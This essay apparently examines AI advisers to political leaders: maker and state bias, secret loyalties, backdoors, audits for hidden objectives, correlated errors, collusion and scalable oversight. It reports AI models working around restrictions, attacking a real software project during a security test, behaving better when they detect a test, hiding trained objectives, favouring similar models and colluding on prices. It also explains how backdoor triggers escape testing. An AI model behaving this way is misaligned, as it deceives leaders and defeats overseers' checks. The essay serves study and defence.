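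Those who worry that an AI could steer a leader answer that human advisers have had limited reach. One biased scientist can't brief every minister at once, and leaders have still done most of the thinking about whether an adviser is right, what the adviser stands to gain and what opponents would say. An AI, they argue, would be a private secretary as well as an expert, summarising the leader's documents and conversations and gradually taking over much of that thinking. They expect the harm to come from many decisions that are each survivable, or from a few important ones, such as dismissing the aide who would have objected, rather than from one particular lie that ruins a country.

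The sceptics disagree partly because they mostly have in mind AI systems somewhat weaker than the ones in the story. They agree that leaders with the stronger systems would be strongly tempted to defer to them on every question of strategy. But they see this as a problem of deferring to a more competent adviser, and think the word "persuasion" misdescribes it.

The sceptics' description seems better, and it suggests different remedies. The politician in the story believes the AI because it is usually right, so training in resisting clever arguments would not help much. Keeping some sources of information that don't pass through the AI would be more useful. For example, the politician could speak to the aide in person and have an official read a random sample of the original documents to see what the summaries left out.

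## Whose interests might an AI adviser serve, and can the user find out?

An AI adviser might steer a leader to benefit the company that made it, to benefit a foreign government or an insider who tampered with it, or to pursue misaligned aims of its own. There is public evidence that makers and governments influence what chatbots say, and that AI systems sometimes act against their makers' wishes. The evidence for secret tampering comes mostly from experiments, in which auditors often fail to find what the researchers hid.

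### The company that made it

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Grok displayed its steps, which included a search for Musk's posts on the subject, and then answered "Israel". Willison found nothing in Grok's standing instructions that told it to do this. He guessed that Grok, when asked for its own views, looked for Musk's because he owned xAI. xAI soon gave a similar explanation and changed the instructions.

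If that explanation is right, a maker's views can influence an AI's answers without anyone at the company intending it. Users found out because Grok displayed its searches. If Grok had picked up Musk's opinions during training, it could have given the same answer without a search that users could see.

The wording of the question also mattered. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok wrote a long comparison and did not look up Musk. Leaders usually ask what they should do, not what the chatbot thinks, so the episode is weak evidence about policy advice. It is no evidence about whether Musk's views affected what Grok told Trump about Venezuela five months later.

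### A foreign state

Chinese AI models tend to repeat their government's positions on some subjects. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. On politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as the American models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

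Language mattered even more for Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model. CAISI found that it matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and that it censored very little in Spanish or Arabic. A ministry that tested Kimi only in English could badly underestimate the bias in the answers its analysts get in Chinese.

CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, so its choice of tests deserves some scrutiny. A test of agreement with the Chinese Communist Party can't show whether American models favour Washington. Testers can look for bias towards the party because its positions on subjects such as Taiwan are public. It would be much harder to tell whether an AI favours China when a minister asks it who should run a port, because nobody has a list of correct answers.

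A foreign state could also exploit an adviser it had no part in making. An AI that reads web pages and emails may come across instructions that an attacker has hidden there, and follow them as if they came from the user. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such malicious instructions. But this weakness varies among Chinese models. In a newer assessment, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might be harder to hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. (Open-weight models are ones whose parameters anyone can download.)

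### An insider

An AI system has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately given it a hidden disposition to serve their interests against the user's. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how such a loyalty could spread. A chief executive could replace the company's engineers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation would then pass the loyalty on to the one it helps build, until it reached systems that the army or government uses, without any other human needing to know about it.

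Government officials or foreign spies could also plant a secret loyalty in an AI, but Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the greatest danger. Its scenarios end in coups and assume AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. A secretly loyal adviser could do harm with much less capability, because it only needs a leader who listens to its advice.

In the closest known case involving a widely used chatbot, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects in May 2025. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. Users noticed quickly because the replies were so strange. They would have been much less likely to notice a change that affected only advice about one company or one election.

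Researchers have deliberately produced subtler versions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular signal or situation. Standard safety training did not reliably remove it. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour could teach them to recognise the real signal better, making the backdoor harder to find.

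A model can also pass on a preference through data that looks harmless. Alex Cloud and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. This worked when both models started from the same or a closely matched base model. The result therefore supports Forethought's worry about inherited loyalty more strongly when a company builds a new version from an old one than when it trains the new version from scratch.

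### The system itself

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project during a security test. The model had internet access, and some safeguards were switched off. Anthropic reported the same month that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

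In most of these cases, the AI seems to have been pursuing a task that people had set, by means they had not approved. That is misaligned conduct, but it is weak evidence that an AI would secretly steer a leader towards a long-term aim of its own. More worrying for leaders, the institute's model often called such an attack harmful when asked about it separately, so a leader can't rely on asking an adviser how it would behave.

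### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon has argued in court that a maker's influence over its AI can be a security risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

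Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude as essential to national security. Anthropic turned him down, and on 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

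The Pentagon's main justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He warned that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

The government later dropped the second claim. Once Anthropic has delivered a model for the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot change it, switch it off or see what users ask. The government argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version, and conceded that the technology itself was no riskier than any other black-box AI model.

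On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. She found that the only thing that set Anthropic apart was that the government did not trust it, mainly because it had publicly criticised the government's views on AI. She concluded that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for speech, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no reason to think Anthropic would do so. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

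On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the law depends on what the company does, not why.

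MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority also found no retaliation. The Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety, so the majority concluded that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

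Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words around it in the law do. Otherwise, she said, the government could threaten to designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked. National Law Review suggests that the majority's reading could even cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

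The two courts disagree more about why the Pentagon acted than about what the two laws mean. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law. The majority was right that a company that trains a model can influence what the model does. But xAI and the Pentagon's other AI suppliers can do the same, so excluding Anthropic only changes which companies have that influence.

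The Pentagon has a better argument about Anthropic's willingness to use its influence. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon may do, but a poor reason to suspect a secret loyalty. Commanders can plan around a refusal that the supplier has announced, and a company that intended to betray the Pentagon could have accepted its terms.

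The Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' defence work, but a permanent injunction in California blocks the other designation (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

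### What inspection can show

Lin noted that the Pentagon never explained why its own tests would miss a hidden bias. Before a new version of Claude goes into use, the department and its cloud suppliers give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with human ones. Such tests can expose a bias that affects ordinary answers, but they are unlikely to include the signal that triggers a backdoor. If the signal were a particular sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be $10^{20}$ possible sequences, and a tester who tried a million every second for a year would cover about one in three million of them.

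Governments already face this problem with ordinary software. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Carl Shulman pointed out that Russia or China could search Microsoft Windows for backdoors and stop using it if they found one, but could not be sure of finding them all. In an AI system, someone could hide a backdoor in the ordinary software around the model or in its billions of parameters, which nobody can read like a program. The person who plants it could also gain more than they would from a backdoor in most equipment. Shulman imagines a supplier giving a code word that makes the US military's AI systems work for the supplier.

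Inspectors who can look inside a model have an advantage over those who can only question it. Anthropic researchers later found that a simple measurement of the sleeper agents' internal activity could show with high accuracy when they were about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, and others may not leave such a clear trace. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can give a classifier a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will find. For one simple type of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who has the whole model and its training data.

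Training records also help. In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way for developers to prove which data they used to train a model. This would make it harder for a developer to train on one set of data and show inspectors another. Inspectors could then search the real data for anything that rewards loyalty to the developer. They might still miss a preference passed on through data like Cloud's lists of numbers.

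### How often auditors find a planted aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted would be rewarded by the AI systems that grade models, even when users would not want it. For example, the model had learned that these systems gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to reveal its objective. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with it.

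Three of the four teams found the hidden aim. They had access to the model's parameters and training data, and used methods such as searching the data and examining the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only converse with the model, as an ordinary customer would, and failed. One failure is little evidence, but it suggests that before a government relies on an audit, it should make sure the auditors had much more access than an ordinary user has.

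Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI auditor. A single investigation succeeded 13% of the time, and combining findings from many investigations raised this to 42%. In 2026 researchers published AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they do not disclose when asked. Some have secret loyalties to a country. Auditors' success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour into the model, so a good result against one kind of tampering may not apply to another.

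A clean audit is only as reassuring as the audit's success rate. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that an adviser has a secret loyalty. If an audit catches a share d of secret loyalties and never raises a false alarm, the chance that remains after a clean result is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-d)}{0.1\,(1-d) + 0.9}$$

If an audit that catches 75% of secret loyalties finds none, the probability that the minister's adviser has one falls from 10% to about 2.7%. It falls to about 6% if the audit catches 42%, and to almost 9% if it catches 13%.

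Real audits are probably harder than these exercises. The four teams knew there was something to find, and the people who hid it were not trying to seize power or win a war. An AI may also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its security test with newer Claude models, the models attacked less but also said more often that they were in a test.

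### Training one's own adviser

A government could avoid relying on another party's AI by training its own. Shulman thinks this will be fairly easy once the technology is mature, because each side can follow textbook methods. A government that did this would know who trained its adviser, but it would still have to guard against its own insiders and accidental misalignment.

The hard cases come earlier, when one country or company is far ahead. Suppose the leading country offers a weaker one a treaty on AI safety that includes a share of the profits from AI. The weaker country can't build an equally capable adviser to assess the offer. It also can't thoroughly inspect the leading country's AI, because the leading country won't want to hand over the model that is the source of its bargaining power.

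Open-weight models are a partial solution. A government that runs one on its own computers can stop the maker from reading its questions or cutting off access. But the download would include any backdoor in the model's parameters, and *Sleeper Agents* suggests that further training may not remove it. The Pentagon was in a similar position with Claude, because Anthropic had trained the model but could not access it after delivery.

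A government whose own AI adviser is weaker than a foreign one could use both. It could consult the foreign model about hurricanes, where mistakes soon become obvious, and its own about negotiations with the country that made the foreign model.

### Joint audits

Rivals may still need to rely on the same AI, for example to monitor a treaty. Shulman proposes that people each side trusts take part in creating, training and auditing it. He compares this to election commissions with members from both parties, since neither party would accept a referee chosen by the other. For AI systems that control armed forces, he would want a large majority across political factions to approve the principles the AI follows. A joint audit would also have to check that the AI would not side with its maker against the government, or with a president against the constitution.

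Most voters and politicians could not interpret an AI model's parameters even if they had them, so they would have to trust auditors from their own political side. Shulman suggests that people could trust an AI from a politically friendly source in a similar way, since conservatives might accept an unwelcome fact from Grok that they would dismiss from ChatGPT. But a friendly source can also mislead its own side, so the auditors would need a way to show that their methods work.

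Two countries could test how well their auditors detect hidden loyalties in AI models by running an exercise like Anthropic's. Each side would hide loyalties in some copies of a model, leave other copies clean, and see which ones the other side's auditors flagged. Both sides would then know roughly how many planted loyalties the audit misses and how often it raises false alarms. To protect the leading country's secrets, the auditors could work in a building that both sides guard, and take no copy of the model when they leave.

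Both sides would also need to know that the model in use is the one the auditors examined. They could check this by comparing digital fingerprints of the files, because changing even one parameter would change the fingerprint. Every new version would need a new audit before the leading country could use it, and that country may refuse to wait during a crisis or an arms race.

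## Do rival AIs, or tools built by AIs, give an independent check?

A joint audit takes time and needs the maker's cooperation. A leader who has neither could ask several AIs the same question and act only if they agree. That is a good check if the AIs tend to make different mistakes, but models from different companies often make the same ones.

### Comparing AIs as artillery crews compare firing data

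In 1863 Ulysses S. Grant marched his army away from its supply lines to attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman predicted defeat but followed orders, and the city fell. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) expect AIs to recommend plans that look as reckless to commanders as Grant's did to Sherman. They doubt that explanations will help, because an AI's explanation can be plausible but have little to do with how it reached its answer.

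One proposal borrows a rule from artillery, whose crews fire only when separately calculated firing data match within a set tolerance. A recommendation would reach the commander only if independently developed AIs, perhaps with different algorithms or training data, gave similar recommendations. If the AIs disagreed, a person would look into why.

Artillery crews have two advantages over a commander with several AIs. Firing data follow from known physics, so two correct calculations have to match, and observers can see where the shells land and correct the aim. Two sound strategists may recommend different campaigns, and the commander can't tell from their disagreement which of them is right. The rule would also tend to block plans like Grant's. If one AI in three found such a plan, the other two would outvote it, and the officer who had to decide would probably reason as Sherman did.

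Carl Shulman imagined a more ambitious check in his 80,000 Hours interview. Computer scientists on the left and the right would each train a model to predict events accurately, then look inside it for what it represents as true rather than what people would like to hear. He expects these models to give the same answers, much as scientists of different religions agree about when the dinosaurs lived. A voter who can't follow the details might still be impressed that political opponents' AIs agree. Shulman concedes that others will build deceptive systems and claim to have used the same method, and that a bystander may be unable to tell the difference.

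If a Republican AI and a Democratic AI agree, party loyalty probably doesn't explain their answer. But both could be wrong because they learned from the same books, news and websites.

### How many advisers three AIs are worth

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro by having them estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error on a question was its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Spiro cites earlier research that put the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

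The formula that reduced a thousand overlapping forecasts to about ten also applies to advisers. Suppose that n advisers each make errors with variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

Averaging m fully independent advisers would leave a variance of σ²/m. The two variances are equal when

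$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

This m is the effective number of advisers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Kish's 1965 work. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that dependent sources carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

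Three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent advisers. Adding more models can't raise that above 1.3, because the limit is 1 divided by the correlation. Three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.1 independent advisers, and a very large crowd of them counts as nearly 5. Averaging also can't remove an error that every adviser makes in the same direction. All three of Spiro's models overestimated how likely events were, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

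However, the figure of 0.77 overstates how much the models share mistakes, because Spiro subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast. Three perfect forecasters of coin tosses would all say 50%, and their errors would have a correlation of 1 although none of them had made a mistake. Even people who picked their probabilities at random between 0 and 100% would get a correlation of 0.75 if half the events happened, because the outcome would add 0.25 to the variance of each person's error and the random pick would add only 0.083 (0.25/0.333 = 0.75). The human figures also come from different questions, so they may not be comparable. The three models are old and had to answer without doing any research.

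### Newer models and better tests

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models on questions with an answer key. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which of two AI responses was better in 400 cases. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

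The correlation among the leading models hardly changed when the researchers used weaker models' results to allow for question difficulty. They needed to allow for it because hard questions could make any set of judges fail together. Leading models from different companies also shared errors about as much as three Google models did. The models were judging text, not making forecasts or giving policy advice, so the figure for a minister's questions could be higher or lower.

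*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in models that are now outdated. The study tested 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Across another 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models with the same maker or architecture agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

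AIs are also more lenient when they mark models whose mistakes resemble their own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports this result for nine models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, which marked other models' answers without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, but on a version of the test with an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. If a minister asks one AI to check another's advice, the checker may approve errors it would have made itself.

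### When agreement is good evidence

If two AIs are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, a leader can be about 94% confident in an answer they agree on. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are right on 73% of questions and both are wrong on 13%, so an answer they agree on is right only about 85% of the time. The correlation weakens Hill and Blair's other signal, disagreement, even more, because each AI would contradict only 35% of the other's mistakes instead of 80%.

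Agreement between models is more convincing when a question has many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) put questions to four models from different companies. All four gave the same wrong answer on none of 60 mathematics competition problems, 3% of graduate science questions and 14% of the questions in a broad multiple-choice test. On 30 of the competition problems, choosing the answer that most of the models supported gave the correct answer 57% of the time, compared with 37% for choosing the most common answer from 12 attempts by one model.

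AIs that make mistakes in a long calculation usually get different numbers, so matching numbers are probably right. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two AIs that both get it wrong will agree. A leader can therefore learn more by comparing the AIs' figures for deaths, costs or dates than by comparing their yes-or-no answers about a policy. But matching figures are weak evidence if both AIs took them from the same report.

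A majority vote among models can be less accurate than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always select that answer.

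### Choosing advisers that differ

A leader could choose AIs for their differences as well as their accuracy. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best team of five forecasts on 113 questions about world events. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts, while Grok 4's differed more. Grok was only the third most accurate of the five models tested, but leaving it out of the best team lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. The test was small, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

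*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation between Claude's and Gemini's errors (0.12) across 62 tasks, while the errors of another group of models had an average correlation of 0.90. Since the correlation varies so much between models and tasks, a ministry should measure it on at least several dozen questions that are like its own and whose answers it already knows.

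Weaker AIs can also add independence, but accuracy may improve only slightly. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% achieved by GPT, Claude and Grok as a group of three.

A person may be a more independent check than another AI. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested how well people and four AI models could spot fake images of the kind someone might submit as legal evidence. The AIs tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.84. The correlation between people and any one AI was only 0.26 to 0.34. This independence is of limited use if the person is much less accurate than the AI, as with the fake hotel reviews. But when three AIs agree, a person's disagreement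 is a stronger reason for a leader to look again than a fourth AI's agreement is to go ahead.

### Why different companies' AIs make the same mistakes

Companies train their models on much of the same public internet, including its errors. Spiro found signs of this by comparing the models with people who made forecasts before ChatGPT existed. Both overestimated the chance of technological events by about 25 percentage points. The comparison used only 16 questions, so it is suggestive at best. But if models do inherit errors this way, AIs built by opposed political parties could agree on a mistake that most people were making when they wrote the training data.

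Most AI companies also build their models on the same basic architecture and then train them on people's ratings of their answers. This training could reward the same habits in rival models.

Developers may also train one model on another's answers, which can pass on mistakes along with skills. The experiment in which a model picked up a liking for owls from lists of numbers suggests that some traits could spread without anyone seeing them in the data. Researchers call this subliminal learning and disagree about how reliably it occurs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of training only a small add-on, a method that takes less computing power. In some cases it also disappeared when they removed the standing instructions that the model had seen in training.

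*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) contradicts part of this. It found that subliminal learning does not require an add-on, and that the two models need not share their starting parameters, training text, size or architecture. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that hidden traits pass much more weakly between different models than between copies of the same one. A preference could perhaps spread from one company's AI to another's, but these experiments tracked planted traits, such as a love of cats, and are not evidence that subliminal learning causes the mistakes rival advisers share.

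Researchers do not know how much each cause of these shared errors contributes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge made many of the same errors, but could not determine from its data whether the cause was shared training or something else, such as reading instructions too literally. A government that wants a more independent second adviser therefore can't be sure what to change when it builds one.

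### Shared errors and collusion

Advisers collude if they coordinate to mislead the leader, but they can share an error without coordinating, as when two honest AIs repeat the same flawed study. The experiments with answer keys are evidence of shared errors. The judges that favoured similar models may have failed to recognise mistakes they would have made themselves, which is a simpler explanation than collusion.

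Some evidence from simulated markets suggests that AIs can collude. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pricing agents based on language models compete. The agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude. Each agent had a reason to cooperate because it profited when the other kept its prices high. Two AI advisers would need a comparable reason to mislead a minister together.

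AIs with a shared reason to deceive might not need to exchange messages to coordinate. Two copies of a misaligned model could work out the same lie separately, and so could two models with the same secret loyalty. Tests for shared errors could miss this, just as a track record can fail to reveal an adviser that skews its advice only when the stakes are high.

Staff can make collusion harder by keeping each AI from seeing the others' answers. They can also plant errors in advice and ask another AI to check it, sometimes naming the model that supposedly wrote it and sometimes not. If the checker reports fewer errors when it is told that its own maker's model wrote the advice, it is favouring that model, whatever the cause.

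### Software that AIs write

A ministry could also check its adviser with software, such as a program that recalculates every figure in a briefing. But if an AI wrote the program, the ministry has to trust that AI as well. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an extreme form of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine code, which computers run. A compiler also has source code, which it can translate to produce a new copy of itself.

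Thompson showed how to hide a backdoor by changing a compiler in two ways. The first change made the compiler add a secret password whenever it translated the program that logs users in. The second made it add both changes whenever it translated a compiler. An attacker would translate the altered compiler's source code once, install the resulting compiler and then delete the changes from the source code. Anyone who read the source code of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong. But the installed compiler would still add the backdoor to every new login program and both changes to every new compiler.

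David Wheeler published a remedy called diverse double-compiling in 2005 and developed it further in his 2009 doctoral thesis. Suppose a ministry suspects a compiler, Alpha, and has Alpha's published source code. The ministry also needs an unrelated compiler, Beta.

1. The ministry uses Beta to translate Alpha's source code, which produces a new compiler, Gamma. Gamma's machine code will differ from Alpha's, because Beta has its own way of translating. But Gamma should behave as the source code says.
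2. It uses Gamma to translate the same source code again, which produces Delta.
3. It compares Delta with Alpha, bit by bit. If Alpha is honest and someone originally made it by having it translate its own source code, Alpha and Gamma follow the same instructions. They should therefore turn that source code into exactly the same machine code, so Delta and Alpha should be identical.

If they differ, the ministry has to find out whether Alpha contains something hidden or the difference has an innocent cause, such as a date stamp. If they match, Alpha contains nothing that its source code doesn't describe, though people still have to read the source code to see whether it is safe. Wheeler used the method on GCC, a widely used compiler, and to expose a flaw deliberately planted in a Lisp compiler.

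Beta can have flaws, or even hidden changes of its own, as long as none of them affects this particular translation in the same way. An attacker would have to coordinate changes to both compilers, and the ministry can make that harder by choosing a Beta with a different origin.

The method works because the source code and the rules for translating it determine exactly what the final machine code should be. No document determines in the same way whether a minister should sign a treaty, so agreement or disagreement between two advisers doesn't prove whether they are honest. Aitchison and colleagues note that even a single model's forecasts vary between runs, partly for technical reasons that users generally can't control. Unrelated AIs also often make the same mistake, whereas two unrelated compilers are unlikely to contain the same backdoor.

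Comparing outputs can still help with the calculations behind a decision. If an AI writes a program to estimate the cost of a pension reform, a ministry can have another company's AI write a second program from the same rules. It can run both on a million imaginary pensioners and investigate every difference. Both AIs might misread a rule in the same way, so a person should also work through a few cases by hand. Where possible, the ministry should let the AI do the difficult work and check the result with a small, well-tested program, as mathematicians do when they use Lean to check proofs.

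### Advisers with opposed interests

Biased advisers can be useful if their biases conflict. Suppose the right budget for flood defences could be anything from nothing to £100 million, with every figure equally likely. An adviser knows the right figure but always wants the minister to spend £20 million more. The minister can't take the adviser's figures at face value, because it would then add £20 million.

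A 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel shows how little such an adviser can credibly tell the minister. In this example, the adviser knows the right figure but can credibly say at most whether it is above or below £10 million. The minister then spends the middle of the range the adviser names, either £55 million or £5 million. If the right figure is exactly £10 million, the adviser wants £30 million, which is equally far from both. If the right figure is higher, the adviser prefers £55 million, and if it is lower, the adviser prefers £5 million, so it has no reason to lie about which range is correct.

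In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan asked whether it helps a minister to consult a second adviser who has heard what the first one said. If both advisers want the minister to overspend, consulting both is never better than consulting only the less biased one. If one wants the minister to spend too much and the other too little, consulting both always helps, because each has a reason to correct the other's exaggerations. The minister still won't learn everything from one round of advice, but might if the advisers can also rebut each other. Structured debate before a judge takes this idea further.

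The official who asked ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI would therefore get a better second opinion from a consumer group's AI set up to argue for strict rules than from Google's Gemini, even though the consumer group's AI is biased too.

Krishna and Morgan's result depends on assumptions that may fail for AI advisers. In their model, both advisers know the truth, but real AIs may share a mistake that neither has any reason to correct. The minister in the model also knows which way each adviser leans and by how much, which would not be true if one had a secret loyalty. The model also assumes that the advisers don't make a deal with each other.

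Opponents on one question may be allies on another. AIs built by a country's two main parties might expose each other's false claims about taxes but both defend an electoral law that keeps smaller parties out. A weaker country considering a treaty on AI safety could ask an AI from the leading country's main rival to look for traps in it. That AI would have a reason to point out real traps, and also to invent some if the rival wanted the treaty to fail. The weaker country should therefore ask the AI to name the clause behind each objection, so that the country's own lawyers can check it.

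## Can a weaker judge test the arguments of a stronger adviser?

Checking an argument is often easier than finding it, so lawyers can often check an objection to a treaty even if they would never have thought of it themselves. Factoring 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can quickly confirm that it equals 83 × 97. Carl Shulman suggested in his 80,000 Hours interview that a country with weaker AI could use this difference in difficulty. Its own models would cross-examine the leading country's model, which might then have to reveal the truth despite being more capable.

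Shulman would hold the stronger model to rules that make lying difficult, such as stating its hypotheses before an experiment, filming the experiment and giving consistent answers. Researchers could test these rules by rewarding a strong model for deceiving a weaker judge while following the rules. The rules would be worth using if models could convince the judge when they were honest but not when they lied. He said Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had made some progress on a similar test, in which GPT-4 tried to hide backdoors in computer code.

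Some claims are much harder to check than others. If an adviser says a treaty contains no traps, it cannot point to a clause as proof, so a judge would have to search the whole text to be sure.

### Three ways to question an adviser

Scalable oversight means methods that let a weaker judge, human or machine, supervise a more capable AI system. Suppose a finance minister has to decide whether rescuing a failing bank will cost more than it saves.

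In consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer, and a judge questions the adviser before deciding. For example, an adviser might tell a minister that rescuing a bank will cost £5 billion and prevent losses of £20 billion. The minister asks where the £20 billion comes from, and the adviser replies that three other banks would fail. Most people use chatbots in much this way, but in experiments the adviser usually has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

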